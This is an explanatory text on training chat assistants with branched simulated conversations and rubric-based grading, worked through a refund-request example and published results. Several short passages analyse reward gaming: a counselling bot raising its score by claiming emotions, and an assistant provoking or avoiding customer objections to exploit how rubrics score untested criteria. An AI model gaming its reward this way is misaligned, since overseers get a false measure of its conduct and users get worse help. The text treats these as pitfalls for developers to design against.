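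Sibling branches need to be graded over the same number of later exchanges because some faults take time to appear. If the grader reads two more exchanges after one reply and five after the other, the second reply has more chances to lead to a forbidden refund. A branch that ends early on its own can stay shorter, since the reply may have resolved the request sooner.

The grader also has to apply the same standard to every branch. Scoring each transcript separately, in the same format, keeps the grader from favouring whichever comes first. If the grader gives different scores when it rereads a transcript, the developer needs more continuations to average out the noise.

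Even a sound comparison measures only the overall difference between two replies. If one reply politely asks for the date and the other curtly refuses, the scores don't show how much of the difference comes from the question and how much from the tone.

### Two replies to the refund request

Suppose the prefix is the customer's opening request for a refund on her kettle. Reply A asks when she bought it. Reply B immediately refuses the refund, saying that the shop cannot refund purchases older than 30 days. The developer runs three continuations of each reply, and the customer objects twice in each of the six. The score is the share of the four criteria met.

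| Reply | What happens afterwards | Criteria met | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | States the rule, holds firm, offers no alternative | a, b, c | 0.75 | +0.52 |
| A | States the rule, gives in, offers no alternative | a, b | 0.50 | −0.52 |
| A | States the rule, holds firm, offers store credit | a, b, c, d | 1.00 | +1.57 |
| B | Holds firm, offers no alternative | b, c | 0.50 | −0.52 |
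| B | Holds firm, offers store credit | b, c, d | 0.75 | +0.52 |
| B | Gives in, offers no alternative | b | 0.25 | −1.57 |

Reply A averages 0.75 and reply B 0.50. Each set of scores has a standard deviation of 0.25, so the standard error of the difference is

$$
\sqrt{\frac{0.25^2}{3} + \frac{0.25^2}{3}} \approx 0.20
$$

The difference of 0.25 is only a little larger than its standard error. If the two replies were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear in more than a quarter of such experiments. Reducing the standard error to 0.10 would take about 13 continuations per reply, or 26 conversations for a single comparison.

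If the true averages for A and B are 0.75 and 0.50 and the scores are roughly normally distributed, B will score higher than A about 24% of the time with one continuation per reply. Three continuations reduce this to 11%, and thirteen to less than 1%. With a fixed budget, a developer has to choose between many pairs with frequent mistakes and fewer pairs that are mostly right.

For DPO, reply A becomes the preferred answer and reply B the dispreferred one. The later turns determine the ranking but are not part of either answer. For GRPO, the six conversations can form one group, which gives the advantages in the last column. The question about the date appears in all three of A's conversations, so the advantages for that question average +0.52, although one of those conversations went badly. The later turns keep their own advantages, so training discourages the policy from giving in but not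 from asking about the date.

A developer could instead treat the two averages as the whole group, but standardising two unequal numbers always gives +1 and −1, whatever the gap between them. Yu and colleagues subtract the siblings' mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In their example, one of five siblings scores 4 and the others score 0, which gives credits of +3.2 and −0.8. For the refund replies, this method gives +0.125 and −0.125.

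With more candidate replies, chance alone produces a larger gap between the highest and lowest average scores. If the policy writes four equally good replies, each with three continuations and the same spread of scores as above, that gap will be about 0.30. A pair made from the top and bottom of a noisy ranking can therefore look convincing without teaching the policy anything useful.

### CollabLLM's forward sampling

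Wu and colleagues wanted assistants to ask about unclear requests instead of guessing. Clarifying questions tend to score poorly when a grader sees only the next reply, because the benefit comes later. To create training data, they used the following procedure:

1. GPT-4o-mini plays a user who knows the goal, such as a finished article, but makes vague requests at first.
2. An assistant model writes several candidate replies.
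3. The assistant and simulated user continue from each candidate for up to two more exchanges, and do this three times.
4. Each continuation receives a score, and the average becomes the candidate's score.
5. A higher-ranked and a lower-ranked candidate form a preference pair.
6. The best candidate joins the conversation, along with the user's response from one of its continuations, and the procedure repeats.

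The score for a conversation is

$$
R = S - \min(\lambda T, 1) + E
$$

where $S$ measures success at the task, $T$ is the number of tokens, $\lambda$ sets the penalty for length, and $E$ is a language model's rating of the assistant's engagement, from 0 to 1.

Look-ahead can raise the score of a clarifying question. In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code at once but also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't request. The other asks about the details first. A grader that rates immediate helpfulness scores the first reply higher. Both replies score zero on a test of the code, because the first reply's code is wrong and the second has no code yet. With a look-ahead of two or three exchanges, the question scores much higher, because the user answers it and the assistant then writes correct code.

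In document editing, Wu and colleagues compared rewards based on the reply alone with rewards based on looking ahead one, two or three exchanges. Looking further ahead generally improved the documents and made the conversations more efficient. They chose two exchanges to balance these gains against the extra computation.

Llama-3.1-8B was trained on data from 500 simulated tasks in each of three areas. The table compares two trained versions with the original model and with the original model prompted to ask questions.

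| Model | Documents (BLEU) | Code (pass rate) | Mathematics (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Prompted to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| DPO on prepared pairs | 36.4 | 12.3% | 15.5% |
| Further DPO on its own conversations | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% over the prompted model, with absolute gains of 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points. Wang and colleagues ran a reproduction for their comparison of static and live training and found no gain in mathematics, so the benefit may depend on the model and the simulator.

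GPT-4o wrote the assistant's side of the prepared data, including the later turns. The scores therefore estimate how well a reply turns out if GPT-4o continues the conversation, although the model being trained is much smaller. A good question helps less if the model then uses the answer badly. The further training removes this mismatch because the trained model itself takes part in the simulations. It improved the results by at most one point, which is two problems on the set of 200 mathematics problems.

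The scores of the prepared pairs also show how noisy such comparisons can be. In coding, the chosen replies averaged 0.49 (standard deviation 0.62) and the rejected ones 0.21 (standard deviation 0.76). Much of this spread comes from differences in task difficulty, which cancel within a pair. But the chosen replies would score higher on average even if all the candidates were equally good, because the procedure selected them for their scores.

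The training also made the model sometimes ask for clarification unnecessarily. On a separate set of questions about short stories, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. The trained assistant did better in a study with 201 people, but the study compared complete assistants, so it cannot show how much look-ahead contributed.

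### REFUEL

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, use only one continuation per reply. Their method, REFUEL, randomly picks a conversation length of one to five exchanges and a turn within it. The policy holds a complete conversation with a simulated user played by Llama-3.1-70B. The method then goes back to the chosen turn, has the policy write another reply, and continues the conversation to the same length. A reward model trained to predict people's preferences scores both conversations.

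Going back to an earlier point is difficult in many areas of reinforcement learning, but with a language model the developer only has to supply the earlier text again.

Let $a$ and $a'$ be the two replies and $R$ and $R'$ the scores of the conversations that follow. The function $h$ is the same as in DPO, with the policy at the start of the training round as the frozen copy. REFUEL minimises

$$
\left(\frac{h(a) - h(a')}{\eta} - (R - R')\right)^2
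$$

where $\eta$ sets how far the policy moves for a given difference in score. If reply A's conversation scores 0.75 and reply B's 0.50, the loss is zero when $h(a) - h(a')$ equals $0.25\eta$. A small difference therefore asks for a small change, unlike in DPO.

Each score is a noisy but unbiased estimate of its reply's value, so $R - R'$ is an unbiased estimate of the difference in values. Individual comparisons are often wrong, but a model trained with squared error learns the average of its targets, so the noise from single continuations should average out with enough examples.

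Preference pairs made from single continuations lack this property. Suppose one reply leads to a score of 1.00 in 70% of conversations and 0 in the rest, while another always leads to 0.75. The first wins 70% of the comparisons, so DPO would favour it even though its average score is lower, at 0.70. A shop that wants to avoid occasional disasters therefore has good reason to average several continuations before forming a pair or to train on the differences directly.

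Wu and colleagues list REFUEL, by Gao and colleagues, among methods that learn only correlations from finished conversations. That seems mistaken, because REFUEL also compares different replies to a shared prefix.

Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and compared REFUEL with versions of the same regression method that used recorded prefixes, trained only the last reply, or both. GPT-4 judged 500 test conversations against those of the original model. The table shows the average win rate over five turns.

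| Source of prefixes | Last reply only | Any reply, continued to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded conversations | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| The policy's own conversations | 54.2% | 56.6% |

Look-ahead and the policy's own prefixes each added two to three points. The standard error for a single turn is about two points, so the overall pattern is more informative than any one comparison. REFUEL's advantage appeared late in the conversation. At the first turn, its win rate was 55.2%, compared with 60.0% for the method that used neither feature, but at the fifth turn it was 58.6%, compared with 48.4%. REFUEL also beat the much larger Llama-3.1-70B at the fourth and fifth turns, although the larger model won more often on average.

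In another experiment, the user's questions came from recorded dialogues and did not depend on the assistant's replies. REFUEL again did best, with a 79.6% win rate on one dataset. Training any reply from recorded prefixes had a win rate of only 34.4%, which was worse than the original model and far below the 70.4% from training the last reply alone, so look-ahead does not help in every set-up.

Branching also can't reveal the value of a reply that the policy never writes. Gao and colleagues prove that, if the regression is accurate, REFUEL can match any policy whose conversations are covered by REFUEL's training data, but they don't expect it to find the best policy. If the shop's assistant never offers store credit, none of its branches will contain that offer, so a developer would have to introduce it through a prompt or examples.

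### Preference trees for counselling

In *Preference Tree Optimization*, Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026) tested look-ahead in motivational interviewing. At each turn, a simulated therapist writes several replies. Each reply gets one continuation of a fixed length, and a grader scores the result. The best and worst replies form a preference pair if their scores differ by at least 0.1. The conversation then continues from the best reply. After building a set of these trees, the researchers train the therapist with DPO and build new trees with the updated model.

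Llama-2-7B played the therapist, and GPT-3.5 played 96 patients who wanted to stop smoking or lose weight. The patients differed in age, gender, history and willingness to cooperate. GPT-3.5 also graded the conversations with two questionnaires, one on satisfaction with the session and one on the relationship with the therapist.

Baruch and colleagues ran seven rounds with no look-ahead and seven with a look-ahead of five messages, three from the patient and two from the therapist. That is almost the same length as the two exchanges in CollabLLM, which total four messages.

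| Round | No look-ahead | Look-ahead of five messages |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.45 | 3.45 |
| 1 | 3.66 | 3.71 |
| 2 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| 3 | 3.68 | 3.87 |
| 4 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| 5 | 3.61 | 3.94 |
| 6 | 3.64 | 3.88 |
| 7 | 3.57 | 3.98 |

The researchers compared the best model from each column. The difference of 0.21 in the overall score was not statistically significant, and only the relationship questionnaire showed a significant gain. Look-ahead compares somewhat better across all seven rounds, as it led in every round and by 0.42 in the last. But each round builds on the one before, so the seven results are not independent, and with only one training run for each setting, chance could have had a large effect.

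The comparison also gave look-ahead much more computation, since each candidate requires six messages with it and only one without it. Baruch and colleagues did not test whether using the same computation for more candidates or more patients would have helped as much.

Their threshold of 0.1 removes few replies that scored higher only by chance. Scores for the original model's test conversations had a standard deviation of 0.74. Some of that variation reflects differences between patients, but a gap of 0.1 after one continuation is still weak evidence that one reply is better. A developer would do better to base the threshold on the standard error.

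It is also unclear what the scores mean. GPT-3.5 played the patients and graded them in both training and testing, and its grades correlated only moderately with people's. The relationship questionnaire asks whether the therapist shared its feelings and told the patient when it was happy or sad. A chatbot could raise its score by claiming to have emotions, which may not make it a better counsellor.

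### Adaptive trees for medical questions

Branching suits medical dialogue because an early question can determine whether the assistant ever learns the decisive fact. In *Conversation Forests*, Savage (2025) generated several continuations at each turn of simulated consultations and found that this improved diagnosis compared with training on unbranched conversations. But branching at every turn soon takes a lot of compute, since four replies per turn produce 256 branches after four turns.

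*ATPO* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a method for medical dialogue, branches fully only where the outcome seems uncertain. The assistant gets a multiple-choice question and incomplete information about a patient. It has eight turns, so it can ask up to seven questions before it has to answer. Qwen3-8B simulates the patient and answers only from a list of facts. A correct final answer earns 3 points, a wrong one 0 and an improperly formatted one −1.

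At each point in the tree, the policy writes four replies and the patient responds to each. A second model, the *critic*, predicts the final score from the conversation so far. Let $V$ be its prediction before the reply and $\hat Q_1, \dots, \hat Q_4$ its predictions after each reply and response. The uncertainty is

$$
U = 0.3\,\bigl|V - \bar Q\bigr| + 0.7\,\operatorname{Var}(\hat Q_1, \dots, \hat Q_4)
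$$

where $\bar Q$ is the mean of the four. The first part is large if the critic's earlier prediction was inconsistent with its later ones, and the second is large if the four branches seem to lead to different results.

Suppose $V$ is 0.60. Predictions of 0.90, 0.80, 0.30 and 0.20 give an uncertainty of about 0.08, while predictions of 0.60, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.50 give about 0.02. ATPO rescales the uncertainty using earlier samples and compares it with a threshold. If it is above the threshold, ATPO keeps all four branches. Otherwise, ATPO usually keeps one at random, but occasionally keeps all four to preserve variety. The tree stops branching at 128 endings, and every unfinished conversation then runs to its end.

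Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the variance mixes the effect of the assistant's reply with the randomness of the patient, because each prediction follows a single patient response. A point in the conversation can look important because the replies differ in quality or because the patient happened to answer one question more helpfully. Drawing several patient responses to each reply would separate the two, but it would take more computation.

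The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-8B after different kinds of training, averaged over five runs. The fixed tree kept two branches at each turn.

| Training | MedicalExam (150 questions) | MedQA (1,268) | MedMCQA (536) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no tree | 60.9% | 57.9% | 51.1% |
| Fixed tree | 65.3% | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| ATPO | 65.9% | 64.1% | 53.7% |

Most of the improvement over GRPO came from using a tree at all. Choosing where to branch added 2.3 points on the largest test, but it made little difference on MedicalExam and slightly lowered the score on MedMCQA. The fixed tree put most of its branches in the first few turns, while ATPO spread them more evenly over the conversation.

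ATPO was also faster, reaching PPO's best accuracy in 2.2 hours. PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method with a critic, took 3.0 hours, the fixed tree 3.2 and GRPO 4.9. But ATPO used more computation than PPO to generate its conversations, and the critic's predictions accounted for 62% of ATPO's computation at that stage.

Training on a tree of conversations requires an adjustment for shared text. An opening question that leads to 128 endings appears in 128 conversations, so a simple average would count it 128 times. Cao and colleagues give a policy update less weight the more often the same point in the conversation appears. Without this correction, the policy changed too much on the common openings and training became unstable. When they applied the same correction to the critic, its predictions got worse, and the policy stopped asking questions and answered immediately.

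### What a tree costs

Sharing a prefix saves computation because the models don't have to write it again. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use a simple rule for the saving. They generate $M$ complete rollouts and start $N$ new continuations from random turns in each. A continuation that starts at a random point is about half as long as a full rollout on average, so

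$$
\text{cost} \approx M\left(1 + \frac{N}{2}\right), \qquad \text{endings} = M(N + 1)
$$

With a budget equal to eight full rollouts, the options include:

| Branches per rollout ($N$) | First rollouts ($M$) | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 6 | 2 | 14 |
| 14 | 1 | 15 |

The number of endings is always less than twice the budget, and most of the gain comes from the first few branches. The rule also assumes random branch points. In the refund example, every branch starts at the assistant's first reply, so six continuations use nearly as much of the budget as six full conversations.

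Endings from one tree also provide less independent information, since a poor opening affects all of them. Suppose any two endings from the same first rollout have a correlation of $\rho$. For estimating the policy's average score, the 12 endings in the second row are equivalent to about $12/(1 + 2\rho)$ independent conversations. That is 8 if $\rho$ is 0.25, so branching gains nothing, and 6 if $\rho$ is 0.5. Trees are useful for comparing replies to the same prefix but can be worse than separate rollouts for measuring how good the policy is overall.

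Sharing a long prefix also saves computation. A model has to process the earlier text before it can continue a conversation, but it can store the result for reuse. Cao and colleagues show that the model can then process the prefix once for $n$ continuations instead of $n$ times. This matters most for branches late in a conversation, where the prefix is long and the continuations are short.

A developer can also replace some simulation with prediction. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) uses a model that predicts what users will do after a reply, such as whether they return within a certain number of days. This avoids full rollouts and can cover outcomes that a short simulation cannot reach. The model's predictions may be unreliable for replies unlike those in its training data.

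### Choosing where to branch

Choosing branch points at random is the simplest method, and it gives every part of the conversation a chance of being selected. But it wastes effort on turns where nothing important can change. For example, if a customer has just given her order number, every reasonable reply may lead to the same result.

Guiding branches by uncertainty is an attempt to avoid this, but Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization*, point out that a policy's next words can be uncertain without affecting the outcome. The shop's assistant might be equally likely to begin with "Sorry" or "Unfortunately". Conversely, it might be almost certain to grant a refund it should refuse. Their method, CBPO, uses uncertainty about the next words only to find candidate branch points, then gives more weight to points where the final scores of sibling branches vary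 a lot.

That variation can still come from later turns. The six scores in the refund example have a variance of 0.057, but only 0.016, or 27%, comes from the difference between replies A and B. The rest comes from differences between continuations of the same reply. The developer needs more than one continuation of each reply to tell whether a large spread in scores comes from the choice of reply or from later turns.

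Scorer-guided branching uses a separate scorer to assess the conversation so far and decide where to branch. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes PATR, which starts with four rollouts and scores them at regular intervals. It splits promising rollouts in two, continues middling ones and stops those that score far below the rest or keep repeating an action. The scorer can be a simple measure of progress, a trained model or a language-model judge. Its scores are used only for branching, and the training reward still comes from the final result.

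PATR improved performance by up to 5.0 points on repairing software and 9.3 points on a small navigation game. It is unclear whether a scorer would work as well in dialogue, since progress is easier to recognise in those tasks than in an argument about a refund. Li and colleagues also note that unequal branching biases the group of conversations. If the scorer gives polite assistants higher scores, politeness will be overrepresented and the group's average will shift. Stopping weak conversations early may also remove practice at recovering from a mistake, although PATR keeps the stopped conversations as negative examples.

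Yu and colleagues choose points where a different result seems likely. They look for situations in which every continuation so far has succeeded, or every one has failed, and estimate the probability $q$ that a new one will do the opposite. With $k$ new continuations, the chance of at least one contrasting result is

$$
1 - (1 - q)^k
$$

With four continuations, this is 59% if $q$ is 0.2 but only 8% if $q$ is 0.02. This suits GRPO, which needs scores that differ. In the shop, it would mean branching again from a conversation in which the assistant has always held firm so far but seems likely to give in sometimes. Yu and colleagues tested their complete system on agents in household and shopping tasks, so the results don't show how much the choice of branch points contributed.

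For conversations with users, the closest to a direct comparison is ATPO against the fixed tree, where ATPO's gain was modest. A developer with a small budget could reasonably start with random branch points and add a few at moments identified in her rubric, such as the customer's first objection.

### When the policy and the simulator change

One objection to look-ahead scores is that they depend on how the current policy and simulator behave. The policy changes as soon as training begins, and real users eventually replace the simulator.

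The change in the policy can reverse a ranking. Suppose the shop's assistant can either refuse immediately, which averages 0.60, or first ask for the purchase date. After asking, it scores 1.00 if it keeps to the rule and 0.50 if it gives in. If it currently keeps to the rule 10% of the time, asking averages 0.55 and ranks below the immediate refusal. Once it keeps to the rule half the time, asking averages 0.75 and ranks above it.

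The early ranking correctly reflected that refusing led to better results with the assistant as it was then. A small step towards replies with higher current values should improve the policy. Problems arise when training continues to use old rankings, or follows them so strongly that the assistant stops asking for the date and never learns that asking has become worthwhile. Gao and colleagues and Baruch and colleagues therefore generate new branches after each round of training. Zou and colleagues address a smaller version of the same problem, in which the policy drifts while it is still learning from a single batch of rollouts.

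New branches do not correct a faulty simulator. More continuations reduce random error, but they converge on the reply's value with that simulator. If $b_A$ and $b_B$ are the amounts by which the simulator overstates the values of replies A and B, then

$$
Q_{\text{sim}}(A) - Q_{\text{sim}}(B) = Q_{\text{real}}(A) - Q_{\text{real}}(B) + (b_A - b_B)
$$

A simulator can rank two replies correctly even if its scores are too high, as long as the error affects both equally. An error that favours one reply can reverse the ranking. For example, a simulated customer who accepts refusals too readily might overstate the value of B by 0.30 and leave A's unchanged. That would reverse a true difference of 0.25 in A's favour, and running more continuations would not correct it.

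Suh and colleagues provide evidence that simulator quality matters in practice. They compared assistants trained in live conversations with simulated users to one trained on single replies to real conversation histories, using the same graders, rubric and learning algorithm. The single-reply method had no look-ahead but also no simulator error. Only training with their most human-like simulator, which had learned from real users' messages, consistently matched or beat the single-reply method. Their live conversations did not branch from shared prefixes, but branching depends on the simulator in the same way.

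Testing with a second simulator can catch some of these errors. When Cao and colleagues replaced their simulated patient with a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that the patient's style of answering had little effect, but both models were instructed to report only the listed facts, which limited how much their answers could differ. A shop's customers vary far more, so the result may not hold for them. The developer could rescore a sample of reply pairs with a different simulator and drop the pairs whose ranking changes, although two simulators built from similar models may make the same mistake.

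## Grading simulated conversations with rubrics

The usefulness of branches depends on how well their scores distinguish them, so a developer has to decide what the grader scores. It can score one reply, every reply, the last reply or the whole conversation, and each option can miss different faults.

| What the grader scores | A fault it can hide |
|---|---|
| One reply, given its prefix | A correct refusal that the assistant abandons two messages later |
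| Every reply, with the scores averaged | One disclosure of a customer's address among nine good replies |
| The last reply | A forbidden refund followed by a polite goodbye |
| The whole conversation | A false statement that the assistant later corrected |

Grading one reply suits static-context training, in which nothing follows the reply. *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes this approach for a model that reasons about speech. The reward model compares the policy's reply with a reference reply, given the dialogue so far. It uses a rubric only where the task has explicit criteria, such as a required format, because qualities like a natural tone are easier to compare than to specify.

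Averaging scores over every reply covers more of the conversation but can make quite different assistants look alike. *Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in conversations of up to ten turns with simulated users. A grader gave every reply three scores out of 5, for empathy, fit with the user's persona and human-like conversation. Apart from GPT-5.5, which did much worse on empathy, the model families' averages differed by less than half a point. The models differed by a factor of up to nine, however, in recognising what the user wanted but had not said.

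Gong and colleagues also report a weighted average because, they argue, early turns shape people's impressions most. Their main setting gives the first two replies a weight of 0.10 each and divides the remaining 0.80 equally among the others. In a ten-turn conversation, every reply gets 0.10, so the result is the ordinary average. In a five-turn conversation, the last three replies get about 0.27 each, so each early reply counts less than half as much as a later one, although their reasoning implies that early replies should count more.

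Some qualities can only be judged over a whole conversation. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants for patients, tells the grader to judge brevity, clarity and tone by the overall pattern rather than by single replies. That is sensible for these qualities, since one long-winded answer does little harm. It would be a poor way to grade criterion (b), because a customer may act on a single false statement of the refund rule.

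### How a later repair hides a mistake

Suppose the shop's assistant writes four replies:

1. It asks when the customer bought the kettle.
2. It says that the limit is 60 days and promises a refund.
3. It apologises, says that the limit is in fact 30 days and refuses.
4. It holds firm when she objects, and offers store credit.

A grader who reads the whole conversation could reasonably give it 4 out of 4, a score of 1.00, because by the end the assistant has done everything on the list. Suppose the group of rollouts has a mean score of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Under ordinary GRPO, all four replies get an advantage of $(1.00 - 0.60)/0.25 = +1.6$, so training makes the false promise more likely along with the apology.

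*EIBench* (2026) describes the same problem in emotional conversations. One remedy is to score each reply and keep those scores apart. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) does this to train simulators, but the arithmetic works equally well for assistants. If $r_t$ is the score of the reply at turn $t$, its advantage is

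$$
A_t = \frac{r_t - \bar{R}}{s}
$$

where $\bar R$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the conversations' average scores. With the same mean and standard deviation as before, the three good replies get +1.6 and the false promise gets −2.4. These average +0.6, which is the advantage the whole conversation would get for its average score of 0.75. Training can now discourage the promise and still encourage the apology.

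Scoring each reply separately can undervalue clarifying questions, so a developer may want to grade the whole conversation as well. *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026) starts with a list of what the driver wants, grades each reply as the conversation runs, and updates the list after every turn. It then grades the full dialogue for quality and calculates a success score from those grades and the final list.

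### Criteria that may not apply

Developers usually write a rubric before the rollout, when nobody knows what the simulated user will do, so some criteria may never apply. In branch A of the refund case, the assistant gives in when the customer presses, which fails (c), but it meets the other three criteria and scores 3 out of 4. In branch B, the customer accepts the refusal, so (c) never applies, and the assistant fails (d) because it forgets to offer store credit.

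| Treatment of (c) in branch B | Branch A | Branch B | Preference pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop it | 0.75 | 0.67 | A preferred |
| Count it as passed | 0.75 | 0.75 | None |
| Count it as failed | 0.75 | 0.50 | A preferred |

None of these conventions puts B ahead, although the assistant broke the shop's rule in A and only forgot a courtesy in B. If the shop thinks giving in is worse, it has to give (c) more points in the rubric. With two points for (c), A scores 3 out of 5, or 0.60. B scores 0.67 if the developer drops (c), 0.80 if she counts it as passed and 0.40 if she counts it as failed, so B now ranks above A under the first two conventions and below it under the third.

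The convention also affects whether the policy benefits from being tested. Let $v$ be the credit for a criterion that never comes up, and $p$ the probability that the policy passes the criterion if it does come up. An objection from the customer changes the expected credit for (c) from $v$ to $p$, so the policy gains from objections whenever $p$ is greater than $v$.

If the developer counts (c) as failed, $v$ is 0, and any assistant that sometimes holds firm can raise its score by provoking the customer, for example with a curt refusal. If she counts it as passed, $v$ is 1, and the assistant scores highest when no one objects. It might prevent objections by explaining the refusal kindly, but also by leaving the refusal vague or ending the conversation quickly.

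Dropping the criterion has the same effect as crediting (c) with the average of the other criteria, which is 2/3 in branch B. When the assistant does everything else right, that average is 1, so dropping (c) also rewards the assistant for avoiding objections. It also changes how much other mistakes matter. Forgetting store credit lowers the score by a third with a calm customer, but by a quarter with one who presses.

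*PatientAgentBench* has an explicit rule that the grader gives 4 out of 5 when a conversation is too short to assess, and 5 only when the conversation demonstrates the quality. A 4 is three quarters of the way from 1 to 5, and the same credit for (c) would give branch B a score of 0.69. An assistant that holds firm more than 75% of the time would then score higher on average if tested, while one that holds firm less often would score higher by avoiding the test.

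A developer could set $v$ to the rate at which her assistant currently passes (c) under pressure, and update it during training. On average, the policy would then gain nothing by provoking or preventing objections. A simpler solution is to start the branches just after the customer's first objection, so that (c) applies in all of them. The developer can test separately whether the assistant's refusals provoke objections. She also has to define what counts as pressing. "Are you sure?" could be a challenge or an honest question, and if the grader classifies it differently in two sibling branches, their scores will differ for no good reason.

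### Criteria for a particular conversation

The problem mostly disappears when the grader scores one reply to a fixed prefix, because whoever writes the criteria can read the prefix first. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, grades replies in medical conversations this way. Each criterion has a description and a positive or negative number of points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

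*HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reproduces the grader's instructions. The grader scores only the last reply, one criterion at a time. It answers "true" only if the reply meets every part of the criterion, although a reply need not include all the examples in a list. A criterion with negative points describes a fault, so "true" means the reply has the fault. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) uses similar instructions, with separate wording for positive and negative criteria.

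For a prefix that ends with the refund customer's first objection, such a rubric might give 5 points for declining the refund, 3 for offering store credit and −8 for promising the refund. The grader can only answer true or false for each criterion, which is enough for this prefix. But if a simulator continued the conversation, the grader would have no way to report that a criterion never came up.

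HealthBench is still in use. *HealthBench-Psych*, which appeared in August 2026, covers its mental-health cases. *JHealthBench-L*, which appeared in November 2026, is a clinician-reviewed version for Japan. It keeps HealthBench's grading instructions, translated line by line, and includes physicians' judgements for comparison.

Writing criteria for each case takes a lot of work, so developers increasingly have a model write the first draft. For *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on Chinese online consultations, a model drafted criteria from the original doctor's reply and gave each a weight between −20 and 20. Physicians then guided the revisions and removed criteria that were too specific to that reply, since these can penalise other good answers.

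#### Rubrics written during the conversation

In live training, a model has to write the criteria as the conversation unfolds. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) introduce CARE, a method for emotional support, in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that a distressed user may first need reassurance, then understanding and later practical advice, so a fixed rubric will be wrong for part of the conversation.

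Before each reply, a *rubric generator* reads the conversation so far and writes criteria in three groups: understanding the user's situation, acknowledging their feelings and helping them move forward. It also gives each group $d$ a weight $w_d$, and the weights add up to 1. The policy writes six replies to the same context, and a grader scores all six with the same rubric. If $\bar s_d$ is a reply's average score on group $d$, its reward is

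$$
r = \sum_d w_d\, \bar s_d
$$

In one case, where a user faced a possible breakup, the rubric gave weights of 0.40 to understanding, 0.35 to feelings and 0.25 to moving forward. A reply with average scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on these would earn a reward of 0.63. Sibling replies share a rubric, so one can't earn a higher reward by getting easier criteria. The generator never receives the replies, so it can't tailor the criteria to them.

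Huang and colleagues first trained the generator to imitate about 1,500 rubrics that a language model had written. They then rewarded it for writing rubrics that gave the higher score to the reply people preferred, using 2,800 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same context, and a majority vote of three people decided which was preferred. They kept the generator's weights fixed while training the assistant.

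The table shows how assistants trained with different rewards did on SentientBench, a test with simulated users.

| Reward | Score | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score from a reward model | 22.9 | 1.3% | 65.0% |
| CARE, generator trained by imitation only | 28.2 | 10.7% | 62.0% |
| CARE with six fixed criteria | 41.6 | 1.3% | 41.3% |
| CARE with equal weights | 64.2 | 34.3% | 24.0% |
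| Full CARE | 91.4 | 72.3% | 2.0% |

The best earlier method scored 79.0. Both the changing criteria and the changing weights seem to matter, but adapting a rubric to the context doesn't necessarily make it better. The generator in the second row also wrote a new rubric for each context, yet its assistant scored lower than the one trained with fixed criteria. The training on people's preferences made a large difference. Huang and colleagues did not test a version with both fixed criteria and fixed weights, so the table doesn't show how much CARE gains over an entirely fixed rubric.

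Fifteen annotators with backgrounds related to psychology also preferred CARE's replies. In a blind comparison, they chose them 51.5% of the time, against 24.6% and 23.9% for replies from two earlier methods. This is encouraging, though the annotators judged single replies and not whole conversations.

In the shop example, six replies to the customer's first objection could share a rubric that includes (c), and six replies to a calm acceptance could share one that doesn't. This works for grading single replies but not for adding up scores over a conversation, because branches A and B would earn points under different rubrics once they diverged. The shop also shouldn't let the generator control the refund rule. A generator that adapts to an upset customer might give comfort so much weight that breaking the rule barely lowers the score.

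### What the grader should see

A grader needs the user's hidden intent to check the outcome. Gong and colleagues show the grader the user's goal at the end of each conversation and ask whether the assistant helped the user reach it. But the same information can make the grader unfair to individual replies. When an assistant doesn't know the purchase date, "If you bought it within the last 30 days, we can refund it" is a good reply. A grader who knows that the customer bought the kettle 41 days ago may mark it down for raising false hopes. The developer can avoid this by having one grader check the outcome with the hidden intent and another judge each reply using only what the assistant knew at the time.

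Whether to show the grader the persona depends on the criterion. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 cases from the logs of a large Chinese assistant, each with a profile of the user's age, region, education and similar traits. Models wrote one reply with the profile and one without. The grader preferred the reply written without the profile 62.5% of the time when it couldn't see the profile, and 54.8% when it could. Substituting a scrambled profile removed 57% of this shift, so much of it depended on correct information about the user.

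Hong and colleagues also tested 19 graders on 800 pairs of replies for which the user's preference was known. When the better reply was the one in the user's preferred style, showing graders the user's profile raised every grader's accuracy, by 10.7 percentage points on average. When the better reply was the one that recognised the user's immediate state or underlying need, the profile lowered accuracy slightly. So the shop might show the grader the persona for a criterion about tone but omit it for the refund rule, which is the same for patient and impatient customers.

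Showing the grader several branches at once makes small differences easier to notice, but the order of the branches can influence the verdict. In a pilot by Hong and colleagues, swapping two replies changed the verdict in 9.3% of comparisons, so they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

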